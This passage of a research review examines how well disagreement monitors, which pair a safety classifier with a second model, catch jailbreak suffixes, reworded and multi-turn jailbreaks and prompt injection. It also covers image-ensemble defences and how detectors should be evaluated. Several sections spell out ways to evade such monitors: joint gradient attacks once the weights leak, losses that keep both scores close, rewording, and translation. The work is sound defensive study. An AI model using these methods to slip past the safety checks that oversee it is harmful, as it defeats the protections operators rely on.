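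Transfer probably doesn't explain most of Llama Guard's 12 misses, since none of the suffixes in the separate transfer test changed its verdict. Llama Guard may have given some of the missed prompts low scores even without a suffix. In a smaller set of 22 attacked prompts, its scores ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. A monitor can't flag a harmful request that it would miss even without an attack, so its accuracy on unattacked prompts limits its detection rate.

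To test whether the alarm was just responding to gibberish, Leong added random suffixes of the same length to the same prompts. These set off Llama Guard's alarm on 6 of the 49 prompts (12.2%), and the average gap between the two classifiers' scores was 0.21 instead of 0.78. Both classifiers can usually still recognise the harmful request when the suffix is random, so their scores stay close.

Leong also compared the gaps for all six pairs of the four classifiers. Optimised suffixes produced significantly larger gaps than random ones in the three pairs that included DeBERTa, but not in the other three. This is good evidence that the alarm came from the attacked model failing.

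Monitoring DeBERTa's scores alone would probably not have revealed the attack. Leong tested an alarm triggered by changes in the distribution of one classifier's scores, using a stream of prompts that ended with the 22 attacked ones. With DeBERTa's scores, the alarm detected the attack in only 2 of 40 runs, because the attacked prompts looked as safe as normal ones. With Llama Guard's scores, it detected the attack in 14 of 40.

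### Why a close relative did well

The best monitor was the model most similar to the protected one. These two models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, had an average gap of 0.90 on attacked prompts, the largest of any pair. But with image classifiers, a retrained copy of the protected model makes a very poor monitor.

Leong tested whether pairs with different architectures had larger gaps than pairs with similar ones. Architecture explained 1.1% of the variance in the gap, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.070). This is weak evidence that architecture doesn't matter. The test pools all six pairs, but three of them leave out the attacked model, so their gaps are a poor measure of how well a monitor detects attacks. Only one of the other three has a monitor with DeBERTa's architecture. Text-Moderation may have done well because of its earlier training or because it recognises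 these prompts more reliably than Llama Guard does.

Another of Leong's experiments suggests that suffixes transfer poorly even between very closely related models. Leong tested ten successful attacks on four versions of a larger DeBERTa model, saved at different points in the same training run. In 28 of the 40 results, the model classified the prompt as unsafe without the suffix. Adding the suffix changed that classification in only two of the 28.

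Today's adversarial suffixes transfer poorly between models. This may be because they depend more than image perturbations do on fine details of one model's weights. The search for suffixes is also much weaker than the search for image perturbations. Attacks on image classifiers began to transfer much better once researchers designed them to, and the same could happen with suffixes.

### Using a chat model as the monitor

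An operator can also ask a general-purpose chat model to rate how risky a prompt is. Leong tested 20 commercial models on the same 49 prompts with a simpler alarm rule. The rule flags a prompt if the chat model scores it at 0.5 or above and DeBERTa scores it below 0.5.

GPT-4o mini flagged 41 of the 49 and raised 7 false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. GPT-5.1 flagged 46 and raised 6 false alarms, but it cost about 30 cents per thousand prompts, nine times as much. Both false-alarm rates are far below the local classifiers' 5%, but the alarm rules differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

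These monitors work because their scores depend mostly on the request, not the suffix. For the typical model, adding the suffix changed the average score by only 0.035. But in 59 of the 980 combinations of prompt and model, the suffix lowered the score from 0.5 or above to below 0.5. The suffix that affected the most models did this to eight of the 20.

In a small test of trial-and-error word swaps, done without access to the model's weights, none of ten runs brought a chat model's score below 0.5. Translating the prompts into Spanish was more of a problem, lowering GPT-4o mini's detection rate from 84% to 63%.

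Chat models can also fail without being attacked. Reasoning models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and operators often cap the total length of the output to save money. With a cap of 16 tokens, three reasoning models used all 16 on hidden reasoning and returned no score for any of 100 prompts. With a cap of 500, they separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Leong's software recorded each missing score as "unsafe", which caused false alarms, but a system that treated missing scores as "safe" would have let every attack through.

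### No disagreement when both models see the harm

Leong also ran a trial with two chat models, using GPT-4o mini as the protected model and GPT-4.1 as the monitor. The monitor raised no false alarms on 150 harmless prompts, but it flagged only one of 50 harmful prompts, 20 of which had suffixes made to fool DeBERTa.

The low detection rate of 2% is mostly what should happen. The protected model gave the harmful prompts an average score of 0.81 and the monitor gave them 0.78. Because both scores were high, there was little disagreement to detect, and the protected model could block the prompts without help. A disagreement monitor is meant to detect inputs that evade one classifier, not harmful requests in general, so a test that counts every harmful prompt as an attack will understate how well it works.

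### Attacks on both classifiers at once

Leong also tried a joint attack on 20 prompts, using the weights of two saved versions of the larger DeBERTa model, one as the protected model and one as the monitor. Both scores ended below 0.5 on 11 of the 20.

Some of those prompts had scored below 0.5 before the attack. The attack fooled both models on six of the 13 prompts (46%) that both had initially recognised as unsafe. A suffix made for the protected model alone fooled both on one of six comparable prompts. The samples are too small to measure how much the joint attack helps, but they show that a monitor of this kind can't be relied on if its weights leak.

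The test could understate the danger because the attack combined the two models' gradients using a shortcut that is incorrect when the models represent tokens differently. But an attacker who gets both scores below 0.5 may still be caught, because scores such as 0.01 and 0.45 may be far enough apart to set off an alarm based on the gap.

Nobody has shown how well a joint attack would work against DeBERTa and Llama Guard. Image classifiers receive the same pixels, but these two models split text into tokens differently, and Llama Guard uses about 1.7 times as many tokens for the same string. Replacing one DeBERTa token can therefore change several of Llama Guard's, which may make it harder to find swaps that lower both scores. Leong proposed this as a possible obstacle but did not test it.

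### Why an attack can stall

A more careful attacker might try to fool the protected model while keeping the two scores close, so that the gap doesn't set off the alarm. Leong tested an attack that minimises this loss:

L = a + λ(b − a)²

The first term rewards a low score from the protected model. The second penalises disagreement, and λ sets how large the penalty is.

Suppose the suffix can't change the monitor's score, so b stays fixed. The slope of the loss with respect to a is

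dL/da = 1 − 2λ(b − a)

It is zero when b − a = 1/(2λ), and the loss is lowest there. If the monitor is certain that the prompt is unsafe (b = 1) and λ = 2, the best gap is 0.25, which leaves the protected model's score at 0.75:

| Protected model's score | Penalty for disagreement | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 1.125 | 1.375 |

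Once the score falls to 0.75, the disagreement added by lowering it further hurts the attacker more than the lower score helps. The attack stalls, and the system still blocks the prompt.

Leong's results often matched this calculation. With λ = 2, the protected model's score ended at or above 0.5 on 14 of 20 prompts, and between 0.745 and 0.758 on nine of those. In two cases the score had started just below 0.5, and the attack raised it to about 0.75, making the prompt look more harmful.

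Other values of λ moved the stalling point roughly as predicted. At λ = 4, the formula gives a gap of 0.125, and the median gap among blocked attacks was 0.108. At λ = 8, both were 0.0625.

The formula predicts the gap at which an attack stalls much better than how often attacks stall. A second pair of saved DeBERTa versions blocked only three of ten attacks, compared with 70% for the first pair, though all three blocked attacks stalled at a gap of about 0.25. When Leong repeated the λ = 2 test on the first pair with new prompts, the pair blocked 50%.

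Even 70% would be no guarantee, because the attacker chooses both λ and the loss. With b fixed at 1, any λ below 1 puts the lowest loss at a score below 0.5, which makes the gap more than 0.5, so the alarm will probably go off. But the attacker can also use a loss without this penalty, and the plain joint attack has no such stalling point.

A monitor protects the system when the attacker can't move its score. If a suffix lowers the protected model's score and the monitor's score by the same amount, the penalty doesn't change and the loss keeps falling. High initial confidence in the monitor didn't reliably prevent this, since the monitor started with scores of 0.99 and 1.00 in two of the successful attacks. Leong's search used only the protected model's slopes to propose token swaps and used the monitor only to rank them, so a search that used both models' slopes might get past more monitors.

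### Flagging improbable text

A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how surprising a prompt's text is, and flags the prompt if it looks too unlike normal writing. It needs neither a second safety classifier nor examples of attacks.

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of n tokens, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

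If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. An optimised suffix has a much higher perplexity because its tokens rarely follow one another in real text.

A long prompt can hide a short suffix. If 40 ordinary tokens each have a probability of 1/20 and the ten suffix tokens that follow each have a probability of 1/5,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 60, although that of the suffix is 5,000. A windowed filter avoids this by checking the prompt in short pieces and using the highest perplexity.

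Jain and colleagues tested both the whole-prompt and windowed filters on suffix attacks, with five chat models each measuring the perplexity of its own prompts. They set the threshold so that no harmful prompt in their collection would trigger the filter without a suffix. The windowed filter then caught every attack, and the whole-prompt filter missed only 1% on one of the models.

The windowed filter wrongly flagged 8.9% of ordinary instructions on average, from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues consider this too many to block outright, but suggest that the filter could send flagged prompts to another check.

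Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who optimised the suffix for low perplexity as well as for a harmful answer. The attacker could nearly always get past the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% of suffixes passed the windowed filter before the attack became useless. Changing the suffix length raised that to 32%. An attacker working on images can usually meet two such goals at once with little trouble. They attribute the difference to the weakness of text optimisers in 2023, so the result may not hold against a better optimiser.

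### Letting a small model answer first

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard that relies on the attack succeeding on a second model, whereas a disagreement monitor relies on it failing there. Before a prompt reaches the large chat model, a much smaller "draft" model writes 20 answers to it. A safety classifier reads each answer together with the prompt, and the system blocks the prompt if the classifier marks more than 15% of the answers (at least four) as unsafe.

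The attack can be detected even if it doesn't work on the small model every time. Almost none of the draft answers to harmless prompts were unsafe, so even a few unsafe ones are a warning sign. The drafts also give the classifier more evidence, because a harmful answer can be much easier to recognise than a disguised request.

Cai and colleagues compared this with Llama Guard 2 reading the prompt alone. With OPT-125M as the draft model, the safeguard reduced the rate of missed attacks by 32.4% on average. The reduction was 57% for GCG suffixes but only 7.7% for AutoDAN, which produces more fluent prompts. The safeguard took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject an attack, while waiting for the large model's answer and checking it could take more than five minutes.

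It also labelled 98% of harmless prompts correctly, the same as Llama Guard 2. A perplexity filter missed fewer attacks in some cases, but it labelled only 88% of harmless prompts correctly.

Transfer may not fully explain these results. OPT-125M is a text predictor with no training to refuse harmful requests, so it might write something harmful whether or not the prompt contains an attack. Comparing harmless prompts with attacks doesn't separate the two explanations. If the safeguard relies on the small model's tendency to answer, it could work even when the suffix has no effect on that model.

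An attacker who knows about the draft model has to find a prompt that works on the large model but gets harmless or meaningless answers from the small draft model. Cai and colleagues argue that the models' different vocabularies make this difficult. The good results they cite come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the draft model, so they are weak evidence that evading it is difficult.

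### Attacks that reword the request

An attacker can also avoid strange text by rewriting the request as a story, a role-play or a hypothetical question. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) calls such a prompt "semantic" if it reads like ordinary text and removing any one short part would not stop the attack.

They tested six defences on six chat models with 100 prompts of this kind. A windowed perplexity filter flagged none of its 3,000 records, which cover the same 100 prompts with different models and thresholds. The attacks had lower perplexity than harmless prompts. Another defence tries to remove a suffix by deleting text from the end of a prompt and checking what remains. In all 1,800 of its records, the shortened versions of a prompt were either all judged safe or all judged unsafe, as one would expect if there was no suffix to remove.

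Rewording is also a problem for a disagreement monitor because it changes the meaning that both classifiers have to judge. If a role-play makes a harmful request look innocent to one classifier, it may well look innocent to the other, especially if they learned from similar examples. Both then give low scores, so there is no disagreement to detect. A suffix, by contrast, exploits one classifier's weaknesses and leaves the request in plain words for the other to recognise.

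There is little direct evidence of how often disagreement catches these attacks. Leong had a language model reword 30 harmful requests up to 20 times each, using DeBERTa's score as feedback. Only one got past DeBERTa, which scored it 0.47, and GPT-4o mini gave that prompt the maximum score of 1.0. One evasion is far too few to estimate a monitor's detection rate. Template-based jailbreaks fooled DeBERTa 1% of the time. DeBERTa was trained on similar prompts, so rewording might work better on a classifier that wasn't.

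A request spread over several messages is even harder to detect, because each message can be harmless on its own. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that reread the whole conversation after every turn, and it flagged only 12% of the successful jailbreaks. Two classifiers whose scores are compared one message at a time would have even less information. They would be more likely to detect the attack if they also read the chatbot's answers, because the attack only succeeds if one of those answers contains the harmful information.

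## Does the second model need a different architecture?

The second model can have the same architecture as the protected model, but it needs different weaknesses. An input that fools the protected model should leave the second model's answer correct, or at least wrong in a different way. Developers can try to achieve this by changing the architecture, or by keeping it and training with different data, a different random initialization or a different objective. Neither approach guarantees different weaknesses.

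### Results for close relatives

The experiments on different tasks seem to conflict:

- On images, Mahmood and colleagues fooled retrained copies of the attacked model at least 85.9% of the time, but some networks of another type only about 5% of the time.
- On speech, Zeng and colleagues detected attacks with 99.56% accuracy by running the next release of the same recogniser.
- On driving scenes, Chen and colleagues got their best results from pairs with similar backbones.
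- On text, Leong's best single monitor had the same architecture as the classifier it was protecting.

In *DENL*, Yazdani, Karimi and Samavi (2023) tested whether small changes in architecture help. They trained ten image classifiers with one architecture and ten more with extra layers or filters. They then attacked one member of a group at a time with the Carlini–Wagner method and let all ten vote on the altered image. Varying the architecture raised the vote's accuracy slightly, from 94.5% to 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.4% to 91.0% on handwritten digits. But nine unattacked networks can easily outvote one, so a single monitor might do worse.

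Larger differences in architecture do not guarantee low transfer either. In *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, Wei, Liu and colleagues attacked the image classifier MobileNet and ran the altered images through four other ImageNet networks. Each of the four labelled between 70% and 93% of the images correctly, depending on the attack. Some of these attacks changed pixels by only one or two brightness steps, so attacks that use the usual limit of eight steps would probably fool the other networks more often.

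Wei and colleagues also tried to choose a good team of checking models by measuring how much their answers agreed beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They preferred teams whose members had low agreement (a low κ). The best of these teams labelled 91% to 97% of attacked images correctly, but another labelled only 83% to 92% correctly, compared with 91% to 95% for a team they picked without using κ. Low agreement also makes a disagreement monitor raise more false alarms.

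### Why a near-copy can work

Two effects could explain why near-copies sometimes make good monitors. An attack closely tuned to one model's weights may push an input only just past that model's class boundary, and even a near-copy has slightly different boundaries, so the two models may disagree. A similar model also disagrees less on clean inputs, so the operator can set a lower threshold without more false alarms. Both explanations are inferences, because the experiments also differ in their tasks, attacks and budgets.

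Suppose 100 adversarial inputs arrive among 10,000 clean ones, and the system flags every difference between two labels:

| Monitor | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy, weak attack | 90 | 100 |
| Different model, weak attack | 97 | 800 |
| Near-copy, strong attack | 14 | 100 |
| Different model, strong attack | 70 | 800 |

These figures are invented, but they show why each kind of monitor can look better in a different test. Most operators would prefer the near-copy against the weak attack because it causes 700 fewer false alarms, although it misses seven more attacks, but it is almost useless against the strong attack.

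The attacks in the real experiments differed in a similar way. Yazdani and colleagues used a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that stops as soon as the label changes, while the PGD attacks of Mahmood and colleagues continued until they used the whole budget. Since the attacker chooses the attack, a near-copy is the riskier monitor for a task with a short output. The risk is lower for speech and driving scenes, because two models can both fail and still give different outputs.

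### Penalising agreement on noisy pictures

Developers can also train models to have different weaknesses. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained five networks of the same design together. Their loss rewards correct answers on clean pictures and penalises agreement on pictures with random noise:

J = −(1/N) Σₙ ln pₙ(y | x) + λ · (average of pₙ(x̃) · pₘ(x̃) over all pairs of networks)

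N is the number of networks, pₙ(y | x) is the score network n gives the correct label y, x̃ is a noisy copy of the picture x, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The product pₙ(x̃) · pₘ(x̃) is calculated by multiplying two networks' scores for each class and adding up the results. It is 0.82 if both networks score a pair of classes 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.18 if one of them reverses the scores.

The penalty applies even when both networks classify the noisy picture correctly. Bagnall and colleagues accept this because they want the networks to react differently near their class boundaries.

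The alarm uses ranks. Each network gives its most likely class a 0, the next a 1, and so on. The system adds up the ranks for each class and takes the lowest total as the disagreement score. Here is an invented example with three classes:

| Network | Panda | Gibbon | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 8 |

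The score is 3, and it would be 0 if all five networks had put the same class first. Bagnall and colleagues flagged scores above 2 on handwritten digits and above 5 on CIFAR-10.

The false-alarm rate was 0.9% on clean digits and 4.6% on clean CIFAR-10 photographs. Faint random noise raised these rates to 30.4% and 39.2%, although the networks together still classified most of the noisy pictures correctly. A monitor trained this way could therefore give frequent false alarms with a grainy camera.

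Bagnall and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 group with the basic iterative method and a budget of 0.03. The system flagged 48.8% of the altered images when the attack didn't account for the alarm, but only 27.1% when the attack also rewarded agreement between the networks. The second attack was no more successful overall, because more of its images failed to fool the networks. The share of images that went unflagged with a wrong label was about 50% for the first attack and about 49% for the second.

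A Carlini–Wagner attack made without knowledge of the defence did almost as well. The system flagged 6.4% of those images and mislabelled about 47% without an alarm. The perturbations were fairly large, equivalent to changing every colour value by about six brightness steps, but networks trained to disagree on random noise still often agreed on a wrong label. Random noise seldom points in the direction an attacker would choose, so training on it may do little to stop the networks from sharing the weaknesses an attacker would exploit.

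### Changing the angle between gradients

A more direct method is to train the two models so that their gradients are close to right angles, since small perturbations then hardly transfer between them. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, trained pairs of small networks on handwritten digits with a penalty equal to the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients. The average cosine fell from 0.209 to 0.002, and accuracy fell by only about 0.2 percentage points.

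Attacks then transferred about half as often. With an iterative attack and an unusually large budget, the rate fell from 27–31% to 12–13%. With a Carlini–Wagner attack, it fell from 4–5% to just over 2%. The two networks in each pair had the same architecture, so the low starting rate for Carlini–Wagner is another case of an attack failing on a similar model.

An attacker who knows both models can still follow the average of their gradients. Adam and colleagues calculate that this halves the effect on each model, so the attacker needs twice the perturbation. This estimate is too high if the budget limits the perturbation's overall length. The average of two perpendicular gradients of equal length is shorter than either one, so the attacker can scale it up without exceeding the budget. Achieving the original effect on each model then takes only √2, or about 1.4, times the original budget.

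Opposite gradients should work better in theory, because if a small step along a mixture of the two gradients lowers one model's confidence in the right answer, it raises the other's. Adam and colleagues reached an average cosine of −0.91 between the gradients, but 44% to 49% of attacks still transferred, more than between ordinary networks. They suggest that repeated steps move the picture out of the region where the gradients oppose each other.

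The size of the gradients also affected how often attacks transferred. In a separate experiment, Adam and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights but gave one network gradients about 70 times as large as the other's. Attacks made on the large-gradient network fooled the small-gradient network 14% of the time, while attacks made on the small-gradient network fooled the large-gradient one 77% of the time. A monitor should therefore have smaller gradients than the model it protects, at least when the two are otherwise alike.

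Adam and colleagues proposed detecting attacks with such a pair by comparing the two outputs with a threshold, but they did not test this. They also noted that developers could train the second network after the first is finished. This suits a monitor because the protected model stays unchanged, but the developers need its weights to compute the angle.

### Training on another network's weaknesses

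Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, used the idea that networks share fragile features. Their method makes one network learn to resist the fragile features of another. To train network B against network A, it takes a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat and goes through these steps:

1. Alter the dog picture, within a budget, until one of A's inner layers responds to it almost as it responds to the cat.
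2. Show the altered picture to B with the label "dog".
3. Adjust B's weights to make that answer more likely.

In symbols, with h_A for the values in A's inner layer and J_B for B's loss:

x′ = the picture z within ε of x_dog that minimises ‖h_A(z) − h_A(x_cat)‖²

B's training then minimises J_B(x′, dog)

DVERGE trains its networks in turn, so each learns to ignore the others' fragile features. Unlike adversarial training, it lets a network keep fragile features that the others don't use, which help that network classify clean pictures.

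Yang and colleagues trained three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked each using PGD with a budget of 0.03. Only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one network also fooled another. The rate was 60% to 70% for networks trained with ADP, the ensemble diversity defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke. It was above 80% for the worst pair trained with GAL, which pushes the networks' gradients apart.

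This is strong evidence that the second model does not need a different architecture. The three networks had the same architecture, yet attacks transferred between them less often than between most pairs of different architectures that Mahmood and colleagues tested at about the same budget.

But each network still had its own weaknesses, and an attacker who had every network's weights could exploit them together. Yang and colleagues describe the group's accuracy under such attacks as "still quite low".

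### Why the angle alone is not enough

Two networks can have perpendicular gradients at a training picture and similar ones a few brightness steps away. *TRS* (2021) addresses this by also making the networks smoother, so that their gradients change less from point to point. It proves an upper limit on how often an attack makes two models, F and G, both give the label the attacker chose:

transfer rate ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

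- ξ_F and ξ_G are the two models' average losses on clean pictures.
- ℓ is the smallest loss that either model has for the attacker's label on a clean picture.
- B is the maximum length of the gradients, and S is the highest cosine between them.
- β measures how quickly the gradients can change, so a smooth model has a low β.

The limit holds only when the denominator is positive. In an example with invented values, the models' smoothness affects the limit much more than the angle between their gradients. If each average loss is 0.05, ℓ is 4, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.5, the limit is 6.7% with parallel gradients (S = 1) and 5.6% with perpendicular gradients (S = 0). If the gradients stay perpendicular but the models become less smooth, with βε² at 2, the limit rises to 34%.

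The training method adds a penalty for each pair of networks:

λ_a · |cos θ| + λ_b · max over nearby x̂ of (‖∇ℓ_F(x̂)‖ + ‖∇ℓ_G(x̂)‖)

The first term pushes the gradients towards a right angle. The second finds a point near the training picture where the gradients are large and reduces them there. A related result in the paper is that transfer depends more strongly on the angle for smooth models, so it can be high when the gradients are similar and low when they are perpendicular. This helps to explain why Demontis and colleagues found that attacks made on smoother models transferred better.

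The paper also tested a version without the second term. These are the shares of CIFAR-10 pictures that each group classified correctly, in per cent, against an attacker with all the weights:

| Training method | Fast gradient sign, budget 0.02 | PGD, budget 0.01 | PGD, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient angle only | 56.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ADP | 58.8 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| DVERGE | 63.8 | 37.1 | 10.5 |
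| TRS | 44.2 | 50.5 | 15.1 |

Training on the angle alone looked better than TRS against the single-step attack but failed completely against PGD. TRS did best against PGD, but it still misclassified about 85% of the pictures at a budget of 0.02, which is smaller than the usual 8/255 (about 0.031).

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* re-tested ADP, DVERGE and TRS in groups of three networks, with one network chosen at random to answer each input. Attacks again transferred poorly between the networks, but none of the networks was robust on its own. An attack designed for random selection beat a standard attack in all three cases, by a large margin for DVERGE and TRS.

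None of these tests measured how often a joint attack makes two networks give the same wrong label, so comparing labels might catch many of the attacks that succeeded. Even so, training for different weaknesses is most useful when the attacker can't get the monitor's weights.

### Separate teams can make the same mistakes

Developers might hope that a monitor built by a separate team would fail on different inputs from the main model. The inventors of multiversion programming had the same hope for separately written programs, and John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

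Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on one million inputs. Six never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same parts. A comparison of 66 ImageNet classifiers by Mania and colleagues showed that neural networks also share many of their ordinary mistakes.

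Multiplying two models' failure rates can therefore underestimate how often both fail. Two safety classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful prompts would both miss 1% if their mistakes were independent, but they could both miss as many as 10% if they miss the same prompts. Knight and Leveson also used random inputs, so their experiment doesn't show how many shared failures an attacker could find.

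### Language models also share mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the mistakes of language models are. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option when each picks according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The term c_exp is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

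For example, suppose two models are each certain of every answer and right on 80% of questions with four options. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option another 1.3% of the time, so c_exp is 0.653. If the two models actually agree on 80% of questions, κ_p is about 0.42.

Goel and colleagues studied the mistakes of 130 models on two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. A preliminary analysis suggested that using Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture, may not be enough to make the mistakes more diverse.

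*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

Similarity also affects how one model judges another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to decide whether other models' written answers were correct, without showing them the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues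 adjusted for accuracy. An operator who uses a second model to check a chatbot's answers therefore has reason to be wary of choosing one from the same family.

When the two models make more similar mistakes, a disagreement monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Choosing a capable second model from another company may not help much.

These studies used ordinary questions, so they don't measure whether attacks transfer. Leong's suffixes seldom worked even on closely related classifiers, which probably make many of the same mistakes on ordinary inputs. The studies' findings are probably more relevant to reworded requests than to suffixes, because two models may misjudge a reworded request in the same way even if their architectures differ.

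## How should such a monitor be tested?

A monitor that flags every input has a detection rate of 100%, and a monitor that catches nearly every ordinary attack may catch almost none from an attacker who knows about it. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret on its own. A good test also reports:

- the false-alarm rate at which the monitor achieved it, which should be fixed and low
- the false-alarm rate on varied inputs from real users
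- the perturbation budget and what the attacker knew about the monitor
- the share of attempted attacks that fooled the protected model without setting off the alarm.

### Most alarms can be false

Attacks are a tiny share of the inputs to most systems. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and the operator uses GPT-4o mini to check the DeBERTa safety classifier. Leong measured a detection rate of 83.7% and a false-alarm rate of 0.7% for this pair. A million requests would then produce:

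| | Requests | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 84 |
| Clean requests | 999,900 | 6,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 7,083 |

Only about 1.2% of the alarms are real. In general, if a share r of requests are attacks, the detection rate is D and the false-alarm rate is F, then

share of alarms that are real = rD / (rD + (1 − r)F)

Even catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1.4%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0084%, or one in 12,000 clean requests. The share also depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one request in 100 were an attack, 55% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

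### Why AUC and balanced accuracy can mislead

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean inputs that pass without an alarm. For GPT-4o mini it is 91.5%, which sounds excellent for a monitor whose alarms are almost 99% false. The measure gives the two rates equal weight, as if half of all inputs were attacks. Here are two invented monitors on the same million requests:

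| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 10% | 94.5% | 99 | 99,990 |
| B | 80% | 0.1% | 89.95% | 80 | 1,000 |

Monitor A has the higher balanced accuracy, but few operators could handle 100,000 false alarms to catch 19 more attacks.

A monitor with a higher AUC can catch fewer attacks at the false-alarm rate an operator needs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, chose AUC because it doesn't require a threshold, and different operators will want different thresholds. But each operator still has to choose one. Suppose a monitor scores every attack above 95% of clean inputs and below the other 5%. Its AUC is 0.95, but it catches nothing at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Another monitor scores 90% of attacks above every clean input and the other 10% below every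 clean input. Its AUC is 0.90, but it catches 90% of attacks with no false alarms.

Real detectors show the same gap. *Learning to Verify* (2026) reports an AUC of 81.66% for an image detector under a joint attack, but 53.8% of the attacks got past it when the threshold was set for 5% false alarms.

Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2017 that researchers report at least the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. Some researchers now use stricter limits. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, built a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a language model will read. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, their own detector caught 65.3% of the attacks and an earlier one, PromptGuard, caught 9.4%. The benchmark leaves out attacks that use optimisation because they take a lot of computation, so the 65.3%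 doesn't measure how well the detector would catch an attacker who optimises against it.

A high detection rate is just as hard to judge without the matching false-alarm rate. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that its two detectors caught at least 98.8% of attacks on ImageNet at every budget tested. But at a budget of 1.0, it reports only that the false-alarm rate was under 55%.

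### False alarms on real traffic

Operators usually set the threshold on clean inputs, but real users may send quite different ones. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this on four detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak inside a chat model, for example in its activations. They set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. One detector, MTK, then raised false alarms on 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the chat model.

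Setting the threshold on real prompts controlled false alarms better. It also showed that the detectors missed most jailbreaks of some kinds, including kinds for which the AUC was high. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the detection rate separately for each kind of attack, at a stated low false-alarm rate, and treating AUC as a secondary measure. An average over attacks is a poor guide because an attacker can use whichever kind works.

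A disagreement monitor has the same weakness when its inputs change. Leong found a similar effect with the alarm that detects changes in DeBERTa's scores. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless traffic included code, creative writing and long conversations. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of that traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

The clean test inputs should also include some that look like attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested attacks that put malicious instructions in pop-ups on web pages. Retraining a detector on these pages cut the attacks' success rate against two web-browsing agents from 91.5% and 87.0% to zero. But the detector had probably learned to react to pop-ups in general. When legitimate notices replaced the malicious text, it raised false alarms 38.9% of the time with one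 agent and 76.7% with the other, up from 1.1%.

Testers should set the threshold on different data from the data they use for the final results. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, sets each detector's threshold to give 1% false alarms on the same harmless inputs that it uses for testing, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. An operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the traffic.

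The same paper also counts how many tasks contain at least one false alarm. This is useful for agents because an agent may read 20 web pages or files during one task. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, 18% of harmless tasks will contain at least one.

### Combining several monitors

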